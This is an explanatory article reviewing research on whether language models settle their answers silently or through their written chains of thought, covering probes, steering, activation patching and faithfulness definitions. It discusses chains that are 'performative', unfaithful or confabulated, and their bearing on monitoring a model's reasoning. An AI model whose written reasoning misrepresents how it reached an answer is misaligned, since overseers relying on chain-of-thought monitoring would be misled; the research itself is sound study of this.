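# When a language model reaches its answer both silently and through written reasoning

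## What does it mean for an answer to have two sufficient sources?

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks it a question, it can answer at once or write out some working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought (from here on, the chain). Developers now train families of models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains, which help a great deal on hard problems. People can also read the chains, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count monitoring them among the important safety measures for such models.

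A model's written reasoning shows how it got its answer only if the answer came from that reasoning. On an easy question, the answer may have come partly or entirely from computation inside the model that is never written down. A model that can answer "Is 7 times 8 more than 50?" without any working will still write the working on request, so its "Yes" could come from either source. If both are active, and each would have been enough alone, the answer is overdetermined. The term comes from the philosophy of causation, where the standard example is a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. If any one assassin had been absent, the victim would still have died, which makes it hard to say what that assassin contributed.

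### How a model writes a chain

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, and each such run is called a forward pass. Every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The model then uses the top layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text.

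*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, describes the step from list to token as a collapse. The top list may hold thousands of numbers, and the model turns it into a single token, which it then re-reads as ordinary text. But the lists in the lower layers stay available to every later token, so information can also pass along the text without appearing in it.

If the layers are drawn as a vertical stack, with the text running from left to right, unwritten information can move up and to the right but never down, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain. When an early layer needs something a late layer has worked out, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) express the same limit as a count in *Ceiling of a Task*. Inside one forward pass, information travels at most as many steps as there are layers. This limits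 how long a calculation a model can do without writing, and 7 times 8 is surely far below that limit.

Suppose a model reads a question Q, writes a chain of thought C, and then gives an answer A. As Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, a language model's design lets each token depend on all the tokens to its left. A can therefore draw on the activations at the words of C, or it can skip C and draw on the activations at Q.

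A path can also run through the positions C occupies in the text without using C's words. Suppose the model has just written "56". The activations at that position depend on both the token "56" and whatever the layers have retrieved from earlier in the text, including the question. The retrieved information need not be related to "56", so the model can use the position for computation unrelated to the token written there.

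Filler tokens make this more plausible. These are irrelevant tokens, such as a row of dots, that researchers insert where the written reasoning would go. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats a performance gain from filler as a sign of "invisible reasoning", meaning computation that affects the output but leaves no interpretable trace in the tokens. The dots contain no argument, so an argument in the text cannot explain the gain. The paper also notes that the gain may not come from extra computation alone, because extra tokens also shift positions and change which tokens the model attends to.

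The silent route is any path from Q to A that does not pass through the words the model writes, and the written route is the path that does. Silent work can happen at every token of the chain, right up to the answer, and not only before the chain begins. The written route also involves silent computation, since each word of C comes out of a forward pass. Deleting the chain therefore removes both the words and the places where silent work was happening, so it may weaken both routes at once.

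### Five ways to connect question, chain and answer

Bao and colleagues sort models by which arrows connect the three items. (Their first item is the instruction around the question, which is close to Q but narrower.) In a causal chain, Q shapes C, and only C shapes A. In a common cause, Q shapes both C and A, but C doesn't shape A. In full connection, Q shapes both C and A, and C also shapes A. They mostly set aside a fourth type, isolation, in which neither Q nor C influences A.

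Full connection is too coarse a category here because its arrows show which things influence the answer, A, but not how A combines them. It covers three structures. In joint contribution, neither route is enough alone. In overdetermination, each route is enough and both are active. In backup, one route produces the answer and the other would start only if the first failed. The causal chain and the common cause bring the total to five.

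The question about 7 times 8 can illustrate all five structures. The model writes the chain "7 times 8 is 56" and answers "Yes". A researcher then tries deleting the chain and, separately, replacing it with "7 times 8 is 46". Because the replacement doesn't mention 50, the model must be able to look back at Q in every structure to see what to compare. The structures differ in where the model gets the product.

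Let *s* be how strongly the silent route pushes towards "Yes", and *w* how strongly the written route does. The model answers "Yes" if *s* + *w* is 2 or more, "No" if it is −2 or less, and guesses in between. Deleting the chain sets *w* to 0, and replacing it with the false line turns *w* into −*w*. Real models are not this simple, but the sums show where the structures differ.

| Structure | *s* and *w* with the original chain | Chain deleted | Chain replaced by "7 times 8 is 46" |
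|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 0 and 2 | Guess | "No" |
| Common cause | 2 and 0 | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Joint contribution | 1 and 1 | Guess, leaning to "Yes" | Guess |
| Overdetermination | 2 and 2 | "Yes" | Guess; with unequal weights, the stronger route can win |
| Backup, silent route in reserve | 0 and 2, with *s* rising to 2 if the chain is missing | "Yes" | "No" |

In the causal chain, the model multiplies only in its written reasoning, so it has no product to compare if that reasoning is removed, and the wrong product if the reasoning contains an error. In the common cause, it multiplies silently and answers from that result. It also writes "56", but the written number doesn't affect the answer. Joint contribution is harder to illustrate with such simple arithmetic. Perhaps the silent route gives only a rough estimate that the product is somewhere above 50, and the model gives limited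 weight to its written arithmetic, so it needs both to answer "Yes".

The backup row assumes that the silent route stays off whenever a chain is present, whatever the chain contains. If the model caught the error in "46" and still answered "Yes", some silent computation must have been running to catch it, and the case would look more like overdetermination. The roles can also be reversed, with the silent route producing the answer and the chain as the backup. Both tests then give "Yes", as they do in the common-cause case.

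In the deletion column, three structures give "Yes", and in two of them the model was using its chain. A written step is redundant if the model uses it but another route would produce the answer without it. The line "7 times 8 is 56" is redundant under overdetermination, and also under backup with the silent route in reserve. A step is idle if it plays no part in producing the answer, as is the case for the same line under the common cause. Deletion alone cannot distinguish redundant steps from idle ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes this limitation in its own method, which removes steps one at a time. A model with redundant pathways would look "decorative" even if it reasoned through several of them. The paper adds that with *k* independent pathways, each sufficient, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them. With two routes, at least one therefore remains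 intact and can produce the answer.

This difficulty predates language models. The philosopher David Lewis based his theory of causation on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains a problem with this idea. Its example of preemption has the backup structure: two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when she sees the first shoot. The death does not depend on the first assassin, since the second would have shot, yet the first plainly killed him. Lewis's remedy was to look at the intermediate steps, where a bullet travels from the first gun but not the second. He had no such remedy for symmetrical overdetermination, where both bullets hit, and thought he needed none because people have no clear judgement about those cases.

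*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates overdetermination in neural networks with a very small example. An input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If one node is forced to 0, the output still matches the input, so someone who runs only that check could present either node as the whole explanation. Setting the input to 0 and forcing one node to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that the node does influence it.

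Planting a false chain is the same kind of intervention, and its effect on the little network would depend on the question. Under the either-is-enough rule, planting "7 times 8 is 46" would change nothing, because the silent route would still produce "Yes". But if the question were whether 7 times 8 is more than 60, planting "7 times 8 is 66" would flip the answer from "No" to "Yes". A step is load-bearing when changing it changes the model's subsequent answer. Whether an overdetermined step turns out to be load-bearing depends on how the model combines its routes and on which false line the researcher plants.

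Planted chains raise a further worry. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an imaginary psychology experiment. The experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, then uses a machine to take over the subject's voice and announce that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word of the conclusion, so the subject must either contradict the speech so far by saying "French" or say something false by saying "Italian". A model that reads "7 times 8 is 46" in its own working is in much the same position. If it answers "Yes", that shows its silent route is strong enough to override a false chain, but not that it would have ignored a true one.

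Real models need not fit one row of the table. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) remark in *Correlation or Causation* that all language models are fully connected to some extent because of how they generate text, and that their internal process is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. The same model could well act as a causal chain on a long multiplication, while its answer to 7 times 8 is overdetermined.

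Researchers can't read *s* and *w* directly off a model, so they use indirect methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the model's activations. It detects information that the activations encode, but the model may not use all of it. To get a forced answer, researchers cut the chain off at some point and make the model answer immediately. Cutting it before the first word is the same as the deletion test. Steering means adding a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its output changes.

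### Why two sources trouble the definition of faithfulness

People who study chains usually want to know whether the chains are faithful. The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The paper gives the example of a judge who trusts a model's stated grounds for predicting that someone will reoffend.

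The definition refers to "the" reasoning process, but an overdetermined answer has two. The line "7 times 8 is 56" accurately describes the written route. The silent route may have used the same product, or it may have reached "Yes" another way, such as by starting from 7 times 7 is 49 and adding 7. In that case the chain describes one source accurately and omits another that was also sufficient. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) think this is normal, because computation in these models is so spread out that a single written rationale captures at most one of many simultaneous pathways. If they are right, nearly every chain is partial and, on a strict reading of the definition, unfaithful.

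Having two sufficient sources also undermines the assumptions behind the tests. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions in the literature, without necessarily endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. But a common-cause model and an overdetermined one could agree on every ordinary question while only the second uses its chain. Another is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Erasure tests, in which a researcher deletes the part that an explanation marks as important and expects the answer to change, rely on this assumption. By the time the model answers, the chain is part of its input, but the chain's contribution depends on the silent route. Deleting the chain matters a great deal when the silent route is missing and has no effect when the silent route is enough.

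According to the essay on unfaithfulness, much of the literature tests whether the answer A is a function of the text of the chain C alone, which is narrower than the 2020 definition. The essay argues that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chain to reflect the model's actual reasoning. A chain could pass because the answer follows from a message hidden under its surface argument. It could also fail despite being an accurate transcript of silent reasoning, if that reasoning also fixes the answer directly. In the second case, silent reasoning is a common cause of the chain and the answer, so the chain doesn't affect the answer, yet it appears faithful by the wording of the 2020 definition. Bao and colleagues classify the same causal structure as explaining rather than reasoning, and regard it as a source of unfaithful responses.

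Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness to survive, and asked for a graded one that would let people call a method faithful enough to be useful. In a later paper, *Aligning faithful interpretations with their social attribution*, they called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and restated it as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. Researchers still dispute what that should require of redundant reasoning. The difficulty is that the restated version requires a causal verdict, and Lewis set aside this kind of case because he had no verdict to give.

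## Can the answer be read from a model before it writes any reasoning?

If a probe can predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model writes the first word of its reasoning, some of the work has already happened silently. Probe accuracy depends heavily on the task. Probes predict the answer almost perfectly on simple yes-or-no questions but do little better than guessing on arithmetic that takes two or more steps.

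### Probing on yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models: two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five had been trained to follow instructions, but not given the extra training that makes reasoning models write long chains of thought.

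Cox and colleagues gave the models four tasks, each with two possible answers. In the anachronism task, the models judged whether a sentence contained something out of its time, such as Ralph speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In logical deduction, they judged from a description of three books on a shelf whether the black one was leftmost. In the social task, they judged whether an action such as "keeping things clean" was appropriate, and in the sports task, whether a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" was plausible. Every prompt included four worked examples with chains of thought and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the models' activations at the colon because it is the last token before the chain of thought.

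Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{d} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The result, **d**, is a direction that runs from the typical "no" question to the typical "yes" question. A new question with activations **x** then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between **x** and **d**:

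$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

A high probe score predicts "yes". The target is the answer the model later gave, whether or not it was correct. Cox and colleagues also shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

The measure of success was AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

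The table below compares the AUC of the best layer with three other measurements. Accuracies are averages over the five models, and the other columns give the range of values across them.

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Probe AUC before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
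| Social | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On two of the tasks, the probe almost never ranks a pair wrongly, and writing out reasoning barely raises average accuracy. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on anachronisms even fell from 77.6% to 67.2% when it reasoned first.

Cox and colleagues explain the weaker probes on logical deduction in the same way: the chain helps most there, so the model presumably works out the answer while writing. The figures only partly support this. The chain helps almost as much on sports questions, where the AUC reaches 0.96. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained most from its chain, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, and also had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. Its accuracy of about 62% was not far above chance,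 and the researchers sampled its outputs with some randomness, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses that no probe could have predicted. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model works out its answer during the chain or that it does little useful work at all.

### Removing the chain and replacing it

The last two columns of the table come from two tests in which Cox and colleagues changed the model's written reasoning. They used 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model finish the sentence "So the best answer is:". In the other, they had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, edit the reasoning as little as possible so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

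Removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Both exceptions were on sports questions, where it changed 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers and 52% of Gemma 2 9B's. Gemma's figure is about what random guessing would produce, which is odd because it got 77.8% of sports questions right when the whole prompt, including the worked examples, asked for answers without reasoning. An ellipsis after four examples with full chains may have disrupted its answers.

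A misleading chain did much more damage. The effect was greatest on anachronisms, where it changed over half the answers in every model, although the models barely need a chain for this task and the probe is nearly perfect on it. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer before the chain but hold it "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. They also interpret the removal test as showing that the final answer does not depend on the chain in most pairings.

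That second conclusion goes too far, because removing a chain leaves the answer unchanged whether the chain is redundant or idle. Editing the chains on anachronisms did change answers, which shouldn't happen if those chains were idle. An answer that stays the same when the chain is deleted but changes when the chain is made false is consistent with overdetermination in which the written route is stronger, or with a silent route that is used only when the written one is missing. On the social task, by contrast, removal changed at most 2% of answers, and a misleading chain changed 18% or fewer in four of the five models, so the silent route seems to determine the answer there in most cases where the two routes conflict.

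### Steering along the probe's direction

To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, Cox and colleagues steered with **d**. At every token the model produced after the prompt, they added a multiple of **d** to the activations **x** at the probe's best layer:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. They raised the strength in steps of 2 up to 20, stopping earlier if the output became unreadable.

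Any large enough disturbance will make a model answer badly, and on a two-way question a model reduced to guessing changes its answer half the time. As a baseline, Cox and colleagues therefore steered with random directions of the same length as **d** but at right angles to it, so that they carried none of the probe's signal. The share of answers changed by these random directions often levelled off near 50%, as expected from guessing. Steering along **d** changed more answers than the baseline did for every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions disturbed them less.

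Under steering, the models sometimes wrote false premises that supported the steered answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In one sports example, a model that had reasoned correctly without steering wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

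A third kind of chain, with both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, was more common than either. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classify the steered chains, and they ran a random 200 through it twice to check its consistency. In the first pass, it labeled 47 as confabulations, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, 108 (more than half) as having both faults, and five as sound. It gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. Chains with both faults became more frequent as the steering grew stronger.

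Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes show a silent route at work, because the answer changed while the written premises still supported the old one. But they steered at every token, including those of the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may only have changed which answer token the model chose. The confabulated chains suggest the written route instead, because the steering changed the words and the answer followed from the new words. Steering throughout the chain acts through both routes, so it cannot isolate the silent one. Cox and colleagues suggest switching the steering off just before the answer. That would remove the direct effect on the answer token, but the model would still be reading a chain that the steering had altered. Separating the routes would require holding the words fixed while steering.

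Cox and colleagues also examined what **d** represents by putting it through the step that normally turns top-layer activations into token probabilities. This gives the tokens that the direction favours. Many were gibberish, but the readable ones included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" for the social task. The probe seems to have found a general concept, such as impossibility, whose presence determines the answer, rather than a stored "no". This matters for the comparison with arithmetic, where no such general concept could give the answer.

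### Multi-step arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, chose problems that should require intermediate steps. A typical one reads "m = 1 + n, n = 2 + 3, m = ?". The model has to find n = 5 before it can find m = 6. The letters vary between problems, and every value is a single digit. The problems have five levels of difficulty and take up to three steps, and some include an equation that the answer doesn't need. After three worked examples, the model writes its reasoning in a fixed format that restates each equation, fills in the value of n, and ends with m = 6.

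Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. Each probe picks one of the ten digits. To date the moment when a value becomes available, they number the tokens so that the chain starts at *t* = 0, and find the earliest token at which the best layer's probe is more than 90% accurate:

$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \max_{\ell}\ \text{accuracy}(t,\ell) > 0.9\,\}$$

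Here ℓ runs over the layers. A negative *t*\* means the value was readable while the model was still processing the question. Moving the 90% threshold to 85% or 95% made little difference to the overall pattern.

For Qwen 2.5 7B on the two-step problem above, the best probe identifies the final answer 17.9% of the time before the chain and nearly 100% of the time during it. The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks because that stretch runs right up to the answer, so the argument depends on the 17.9%. That figure is probably no better than chance. Five of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested gave exactly 17.8%, despite very different sizes and makers, as one would expect if the probes had learned only which digit is most common.

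The result for the sub-answer is less clear. Before the chain, the probe reads n = 5 50.5% of the time, well above guessing but far below the threshold. It reads a value stated in the question, such as "n = 2", 100% of the time, so the method can find a digit before the chain when there is nothing to compute.

Kudo and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the chain by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose one problem has the answer 7 and another has the answer 6. They saved activations from the run on the first problem, put a block of them into the run on the second, and checked whether the model now answered 7. Blocks from the chain, especially its last equations, often changed the answer to 7, while blocks from the question had little effect. Intermediate results also depended mainly on the chain. When the model was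 about to write n = 5, patching "n = 2 + 3" where the chain restates it changed the result, but patching the same equation in the question hardly changed it.

This is good evidence that the written route works, but weaker evidence that the silent route is missing. The researchers kept the text of the chain in place while they patched the question, so the model could get 6 from "m = 1 + 5" whether or not it had also worked out the answer silently. The same result could occur if either route alone were enough to produce the answer. The case against an early silent answer therefore rests mainly on the failed probes.

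### A retest with minimal pairs

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can miss a digit even when the model's activations encode it. The paper uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. If ten versions of a word problem differ only in one digit, any difference in the activations at the last token must come from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten removes everything they share, and a probe on what remains reads the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three of four models, and higher in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reaches only 0.12 to 0.27, because the digit changes the activations much less than switching from one question to another does.

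Shalev Merin then returned to the two-step problems in Qwen 2.5 7B. Before the chain, an ordinary probe scored 64% on the sub-answer and 32% on the answer, higher than Kudo and colleagues had found but still below 90%. At the last token of the question, the same kind of probe scored only 59% on one of the digits copied from the question, while a test using minimal pairs scored 100%. By the 90% rule, that digit would count as absent, so a score of 18% or 50% before the chain cannot show that a value is missing.

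The 0.64 has the opposite problem, because a probe that can read 2 and 3 from the activations may work out 5 itself, without the model having added anything. Shalev Merin found that the activations held more than copies of the two digits. But if they held a real sub-answer, they should favour the sum in "n = 3 + 2" and the difference in "n = 3 − 2", and they favoured the difference in both. That looks more like a general blending of the two digits than like arithmetic. It doesn't rule out an early sub-answer, though, because the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote a sub-answer correctly. Shalev Merin concludes that when a chain follows, the tests cannot determine whether the model already holds the sub-answer.

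When Kudo and colleagues made Qwen 2.5 7B answer at once, without written reasoning, it was right 77.8% of the time, and 69% of the time in the retest. The model can clearly solve most of these problems without writing out its reasoning, so it is puzzling that the answer is so hard to read from the question.

Shalev Merin looked for the place where the silent work happens, using pairs such as these:

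- "m = 1 + n, n = 3 + 2", with sub-answer 5 and answer 6
- "m = 2 + n, n = 3 + 1", with sub-answer 4 and answer 6

If the model works out n early and carries it forward through the tokens that follow, copying the activations at those tokens from the second problem into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Shalev Merin copied the activations at all five tokens between the equation for n and the token just before the answer, at every layer, and got that result in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Copying the activations at the digit that differs gave that result in 88% to 90% of pairs. In a variant where the two problems had different answers, copying the activations at the five tokens gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly because of the activations at the equals sign near the end. The model may therefore carry some information forward weakly.

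The digits' own tokens stopped affecting the answer only after layer 23 of 28. The model apparently leaves the digits at those tokens until it has to answer, then retrieves and combines them in the upper layers in a single forward pass. It could also be looking up a memorised result for those three digits. This fits the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues that the model has not worked out the answer when it finishes reading the question. But the model may still be able to reach the answer silently at that point, because a probe applied before the written reasoning can detect only silent computation that the model does early.

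### What separates the two sets of results

Model size doesn't explain the difference. Cox and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, while Kudo and colleagues used models of 3 to 34 billion and got weaker readings. Both papers tested Qwen 2.5 7B, where probes reached an AUC of 1.00 on Cox's anachronism task but 17.9% accuracy on Kudo's two-step sums. Size may help with a single step, since the probe's accuracy on the sub-answer rose from 50.5% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models to 67.4% in the 32-billion one. But its accuracy on the final answer stayed at 17.8%.

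The kind of task matters more. Kudo and colleagues compare their results with an earlier version of Cox's work and point out that a model can answer the sports questions from factual knowledge, without any intermediate steps. Cox's probes also perform poorly on logical deduction, where the model has to combine statements. With the same models, the same probe and two possible answers in each task, the average AUC falls from about 1.00 for spotting anachronisms, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, to 0.75 for ordering three books.

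The number of possible answers also matters. An AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 18% can't be compared directly, because guessing gives 0.5 on the first and somewhere between 10% and 20% on the second. A rough impression can also be enough to answer a two-way question. A model that has registered only that something in a sentence is out of place can answer "yes, this is an anachronism", but a rough impression that a sum is small doesn't identify it as 6. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and found that a probe at the end of the prompt was right 17.8% of the time, against 18.0% for chance. Those puzzles also take several steps, so the result doesn't show whether the number of answers or the number of steps is responsible. The digits stated outright in Kudo's problems show that having ten options is no barrier when the model has nothing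 to compute.

Training may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than in the other models, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the baseline did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models decide more of the answer while writing the chain of thought, because training puts optimization pressure on those tokens.

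Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got much stronger readings from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They predicted whether the model would call an external tool, such as a function that sets the volume on a speaker. Before the first word of the chain, their predictions had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions. Steering reversed up to 79% of decisions, though here too the steering continued while the model was writing. So training a model to reason doesn't by itself remove early answers. Whether to call a tool is another two-way choice, and it often depends on a quick match between the request and the available tools. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) also uses activations from just before the chain begins, but to predict whether the chain will rationalise an answer that the prompt has hinted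 at.

### A question where the early answer is wrong

In most of these experiments, the early answer, where there is one, tends to be right. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question on which it is usually wrong. A user wants to wash a car, lives 100 metres from the car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is "drive", because the car must be there. Jo first saw the mistake in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, and in July 2026 reported reproducing it in Qwen3-8B, whose parameters are public. Across five versions of the instructions, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, and letting it reason at length first barely helped.

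Jo looked for the answer inside the model using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on activations from unrelated prompts. However, the model may already have written a good deal of reasoning by that point. At the very start of the reply, which is the fair comparison with the other experiments here, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that recommendation. The result also depends on the wording of the question to the oracle. When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", it identified the recommendation in only 2 of 16 runs, even when the activations included the recommendation itself. When asked to choose between walking and driving, it identified the recommendation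 in 11.

This result is at most a hint, because it comes from one question, one model and very few runs. In five of the six runs in the sample that ended with the right answer, the oracle still answered "walk" just before the model recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default answer and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

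## When does the answer settle while the reasoning is being written?

A model that initially leans towards "walk" can still recommend "drive", so a reading taken before the chain begins can't show when the answer settles. Researchers therefore cut the chain at many places, collect a forced answer at each, and look for the commitment point, after which the forced answer stays the same as the final one. This point usually falls well before the end of the chain, but how far before depends on the model, the question and how researchers measure it.

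### Three readings of the same chain

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

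One was an attention probe, which reads the activations at every token so far, learns how much weight to give each, and combines them to predict the final answer. On MMLU-Redux, its accuracy in predicting R1's final answer was 88%, averaged over all positions in the chain. An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, hardly works in the middle of a long chain. It predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, barely above chance, probably because only some tokens carry information about the answer.

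For the forced answer, the researchers ended the reasoning early, wrote the opening of the answer for the model, and recorded the probability of each of the four answer letters. For the last method, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the reasoning so far, but not the model's activations. They asked it to predict the model's answer, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign of one.

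On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the chain, and the reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a chain "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer that the text has not yet revealed, and they regard such text as unfaithful.

To put a number on this, they measured how steeply each accuracy curve rises at every 5% of the chain, and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the reader's. They did the same with the forced answer in place of the probe. The result is the performativity rate:

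| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate is high when the reader keeps improving as it sees more of the text while the probe has little room left to improve. It is near zero when both improve at the same pace, as they do for R1 on the harder questions. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux.

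The rate can be near zero even when the probe detects things the text doesn't reveal. If the probe were 20 points ahead of the reader throughout, the slopes would match and the rate would be zero. The size of the gap also depends on the reader's instructions, which were to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The probe can't answer "N/A", so it gets credit for any weak leaning that turns out right. The contrast between the two sets of questions is more trustworthy than any single figure, since the reader had the same instructions for both.

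Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen 2.5 models on R1's outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The probes for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better at the start and performed similarly to one another, and the probe for the full R1 did best. A larger model presumably knows more of the answers outright, so the same question is easier for it. But R1 also differs from the others in design and training, so size may not fully explain the results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the effect to how hard a task is for the model. It found that models reached the right answer on easy tasks despite altered reasoning, but followed the written chain on hard tasks even when it was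 wrong.

### Comparing the timing step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) asked a similar question about nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of every written step, they recorded whether the model held the correct answer internally and whether the text had stated it yet.

They used a logit lens, the method Cox and colleagues applied to their probe's direction, to convert a layer's activations into token probabilities. They counted the model as holding the correct answer internally if that answer's probability was above 0.3. For the text, they checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the chain so far. The two readings agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen 2.5 32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 92% for a small distilled R1 model on MMLU-Pro, a harder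 version of MMLU.

Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", which they describe as text that a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. But their rule for detecting these steps requires only that the readings disagree and that the answer's probability has moved by less than 0.02 since the previous step. The rule therefore also counts steps where the text has already stated the answer but the lens keeps giving it a low probability, which is the opposite situation.

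This may be common. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from chains in which the internal answer did not appear at least two steps before the written one. On MMLU-Pro, where the share was 99%, the answer tended to appear in the text before the lens detected it. The 58.0% therefore does not measure how much text models write after a silent decision. Models do write some text of this kind. In a subset of 1,704 confabulated steps, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85, and the model's leading answer never changed.

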